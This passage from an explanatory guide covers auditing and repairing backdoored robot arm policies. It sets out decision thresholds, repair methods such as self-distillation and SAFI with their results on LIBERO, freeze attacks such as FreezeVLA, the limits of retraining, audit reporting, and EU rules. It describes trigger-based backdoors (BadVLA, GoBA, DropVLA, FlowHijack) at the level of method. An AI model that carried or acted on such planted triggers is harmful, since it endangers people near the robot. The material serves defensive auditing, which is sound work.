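An inappropriate response needs fixing whoever caused it, so the operator can take the arm out of service based on the paired rollouts alone. Whether someone planted the trigger matters for decisions about people and organisations, such as whether to keep buying from the supplier or report a crime. It also matters for liability, although in many legal systems a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having intended harm.

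These decisions need different levels of confidence. Let $p$ be the probability of planting, $C_1$ the cost of acting when nobody planted anything, and $C_2$ the cost of failing to act when someone did. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Suspending the supplier's other models for a week might do 1 unit of harm if the suspicion is wrong, while leaving a second backdoored model in use might do 50. Suspension is then justified at any probability above about 2%, and 31% is well above that. A false public accusation might do 20 units of harm and delaying a true one might do 1, so the threshold for going public is about 95%. Even the full evidence in the worked example would barely meet it. These harm figures are also illustrative.

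### Comparing the costs of the two errors

An operator who deploys a backdoored robot lets someone else choose when it misbehaves. A toxic box might turn up by accident in one run in 1,000, but an attacker can bring one every day or wait until the arm is carrying something hot.

Removing a legitimate response causes harm even without an attacker. If a hand comes near the gripper in one run in 100, a repair that makes the arm ignore one hand in ten would cause as many wrong responses as a trigger box that appears in one run in 1,000. This error is also easy to mistake for success, because an arm that doesn't slow down for people finishes its tasks sooner. After any repair, the auditor should repeat the tests for people, obstacles and markers as well as for the trigger.

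### Training the policy to ignore the object

The study behind the monitor *TMT* also describes a repair, called self-distillation, for a backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. It starts with two copies of the backdoored policy. The teacher stays fixed and the student learns. At each step, the teacher chooses actions from a scene without the trigger, and the simulator carries out those actions both in that scene and in a copy that contains the trigger. The student learns to produce the teacher's actions from either observation, by minimising the average of

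$$\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde{o}) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o)\rVert^2$$

where $o$ is the observation without the trigger and $\tilde{o}$ the one with it. The method needs no clean policy, because the backdoored one behaves well when the trigger is absent. The table shows how often the robot completed its instructed task on LIBERO's Long suite, in percent.

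| Attack | Without the trigger, before → after | With the trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 → 91.8 | 0 → 92.2 |
| GoBA (toxic box) | 95.0 → 94.6 | 0.4 → 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 → 94.4 | 0 → 95.5 |

The results are strong, though the study calls them preliminary. The weakness is that the student learns to act as if the object were absent. If the object were a hand, the same training would teach the arm to keep moving at full speed. It would also teach the arm not to stop for the operator's striped marker. This training cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a legitimate reason to act differently, so the auditor has to decide whether the change in behavior is appropriate before applying the method.

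Even with the toxic box, the repaired arm puts the soup in the basket without responding to the poison next to it. This counts as a success in LIBERO, but it breaks the canteen's rule.

A policy may still respond to the trigger even if the attack success rate is low after the repair. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a study of language models, reports that one common kind of unlearning often leaves the trigger active but changes the wrong answer it produces. The auditor should rerun the paired scenes and look for any change in behaviour. They should also vary the box's size and label, since a student trained on one version may still respond to another.

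### Teaching the policy to stop

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair called SAFI that teaches the policy to hold still. SAFI takes demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour and replaces the recorded actions with zero arm movement and the current gripper command, so a closed gripper stays closed. The policy learns these new actions together with the original demonstrations of the tasks it should keep.

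SAFI does this at every stage of the unwanted behaviour because a policy that avoids a task from the start may not stop it halfway. Liu, Wang and colleagues let an unmodified policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a repaired one. One repaired policy, which had learned to return the arm to its home position, never switched on a stove when it was in control from the beginning. It switched on the stove in 97.5% of runs when it took over early in the task, and in every run when it took over midway. *TMT* tested its repaired policies only when they were in control from the beginning, so an auditor should also test them with the box already in the gripper.

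On ordinary LIBERO tasks, SAFI cut completion of the forbidden task after a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested it on GoBA, using two attacked tasks. Control passed to the repaired policy either when the gripper first touched the box or shortly before the attack would have finished. The table compares SAFI with three other repairs, with results given as percentages of runs. Gradient ascent trains the policy away from the recorded actions, and RMU scrambles the policy's internal representation of the unwanted scenes. *VLA-Forget* (2026) edits the parts of the policy that handle vision, language and action in stages, since the unwanted behaviour could come from any of them. Incidents include dropping the box and disturbing other objects.

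| Policy after takeover | Box reached the attacker's spot | Physical incident | Arm commands hit their limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored policy | 87.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| VLA-Forget, adapted | 35.0 | 35.0 | 100 |
| RMU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAFI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who recorded only the attack success rate would judge gradient ascent a perfect repair, yet it caused slightly more incidents than the backdoor. RMU matched SAFI here, but on the ordinary LIBERO tasks it still completed the forbidden task after 50.6% of takeovers. With SAFI, the robot held still in 87.5% of the GoBA takeovers. When the trigger was absent, it completed 96.0% of its tasks, up from 91.0% before the repair. The rates come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 runs, and no incidents in 40 runs is compatible with a true incident rate of up to 7%.

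SAFI needs demonstrations of the attack, so it suits an auditor who has already traced them. All the tests were in simulation, used one training run per policy, and covered only tasks where holding still was safe. A learned hold can also weaken over time. In one task, the gripper was still touching its bowl in 72.5% of runs after 220 actions but in only 32.5% after 440.

For the canteen, SAFI matches the response table more closely than self-distillation does, because the rule requires a stop. Another part of the system would still have to call the staff.

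### When a stop is what the attacker wants

In one version of *FlowHijack*, an upside-down cup makes the arm lock into a fixed pose, so teaching that policy to hold still would leave the attack in place. Attackers can also stop robots that have no backdoor. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes FreezeVLA, which used a single altered image to freeze three VLAs 76.2% of the time on average. It also covers an attack in which short phrases that sounded like safety warnings made robots stop in up to 98.3% of cases. A robot that freezes can drop its load or block an exit, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that making a robot unavailable at a critical time can matter as much as a hazardous action.

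A safe-stop repair also lets anyone with a similar box stop the robot. That may be acceptable in a canteen, where a stop delays lunch, but not for a robot that passes instruments to a surgeon. The response table can guide the choice of repair. If an object should change nothing, as with the cup, the repair should restore ordinary behaviour, and self-distillation is suitable. If the object should make the robot stop, a safe-stop repair is more suitable. Other responses, such as gripping a hot pan by its handle, need demonstrations of the right movement.

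### Restricted use and retraining

Restricting the robot's use is the quickest remedy and the easiest to undo, so it is suitable while it is still unclear whether the trigger was planted. The operator can keep the known trigger out of the kitchen, limit the arm to tasks that passed the audit, slow it down and have someone watch it. None of this requires access to the weights. But banning toxic boxes doesn't protect against a second trigger that the audit missed.

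Retraining can remove the cause if it starts from the right weights, but further training on clean data is often not enough. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested this on models that describe images or answer questions about them. In one model, five of six attacks still worked more than 83% of the time afterwards. In another, clean training stopped one attack but cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 83.6 to 8.7. The INFUSE backdoor also survived clean fine-tuning in robots.

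The same study's own method looks for directions in the weights that the backdoor training changed, and removes them. With 64 clean examples, it reduced every attack's success rate to 0%. The study did not test robot policies or legitimate planted responses. The policy's response to the operator's striped marker also came from a small batch of added training, so the method might remove that response too.

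It is safer to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the suspected tampering, leaving out the suspect demonstrations and adding new ones that show the correct response. For the canteen, the new demonstrations would show the arm stopping for drain cleaner and rat poison as well as for the box. This costs more than the other remedies. It may also be impossible if the supplier withholds the base model's history, in which case the operator may have to replace the policy.

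### What the audit report should record

The report should give enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. It should identify the exact weights by file hash, along with the base model, cameras and safety controller. The response table should include the names of the people who approved it and a date showing that it existed before the tests. For every object, including those that had no effect, the report should give the states, positions and instructions tested, the number of rollouts and the definition of failure. It should show the comparison policy's results beside those of the suspect policy.

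The auditor's report should give the two verdicts under separate headings. Under the planting heading, the auditor should state the prior odds, each likelihood ratio with the reasons for it, and any dependence between findings. The report should also list any data the auditor asked for and did not receive. If the operator has repaired the policy, the report should include the results of the new tests, and a copy of the original weights should be kept as evidence. Any later change to the weights, the cameras or the site's rules should prompt a new check.

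### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. A supplier who plants a backdoor in its own product does not obviously count as a third party, though the supplier of a downloaded base model probably would. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies other legal difficulties in Article 15.

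As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, took machinery out of the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will also cover logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organisation, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

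A kitchen arm's policy will not necessarily count as high-risk under the amended AI Act. The Act defines a safety component as one that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A policy that moves hot pans could meet the second condition even if a separate controller handles emergency stops. Even then, the high-risk category covers only products that need an assessment by an outside body.

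The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and machines must collect evidence of changes to their software. CEMA, the farm machinery makers' association, notes that machines will also have to store data each time software that performs a safety function makes a decision. An auditor could use such records to reconstruct an incident, but the records may not cover a policy that has no safety function.

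The detailed standards for the EU's AI Act are late. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025; updated October 2026) lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard for testing a policy for poisoning.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to adversarial machine learning, most recently revised in 2025. It defines the main kinds of poisoning and backdoor attack and describes mitigations and their limits. The guide is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to audit a robot, but a contract can use its definitions to specify what a supplier must disclose.
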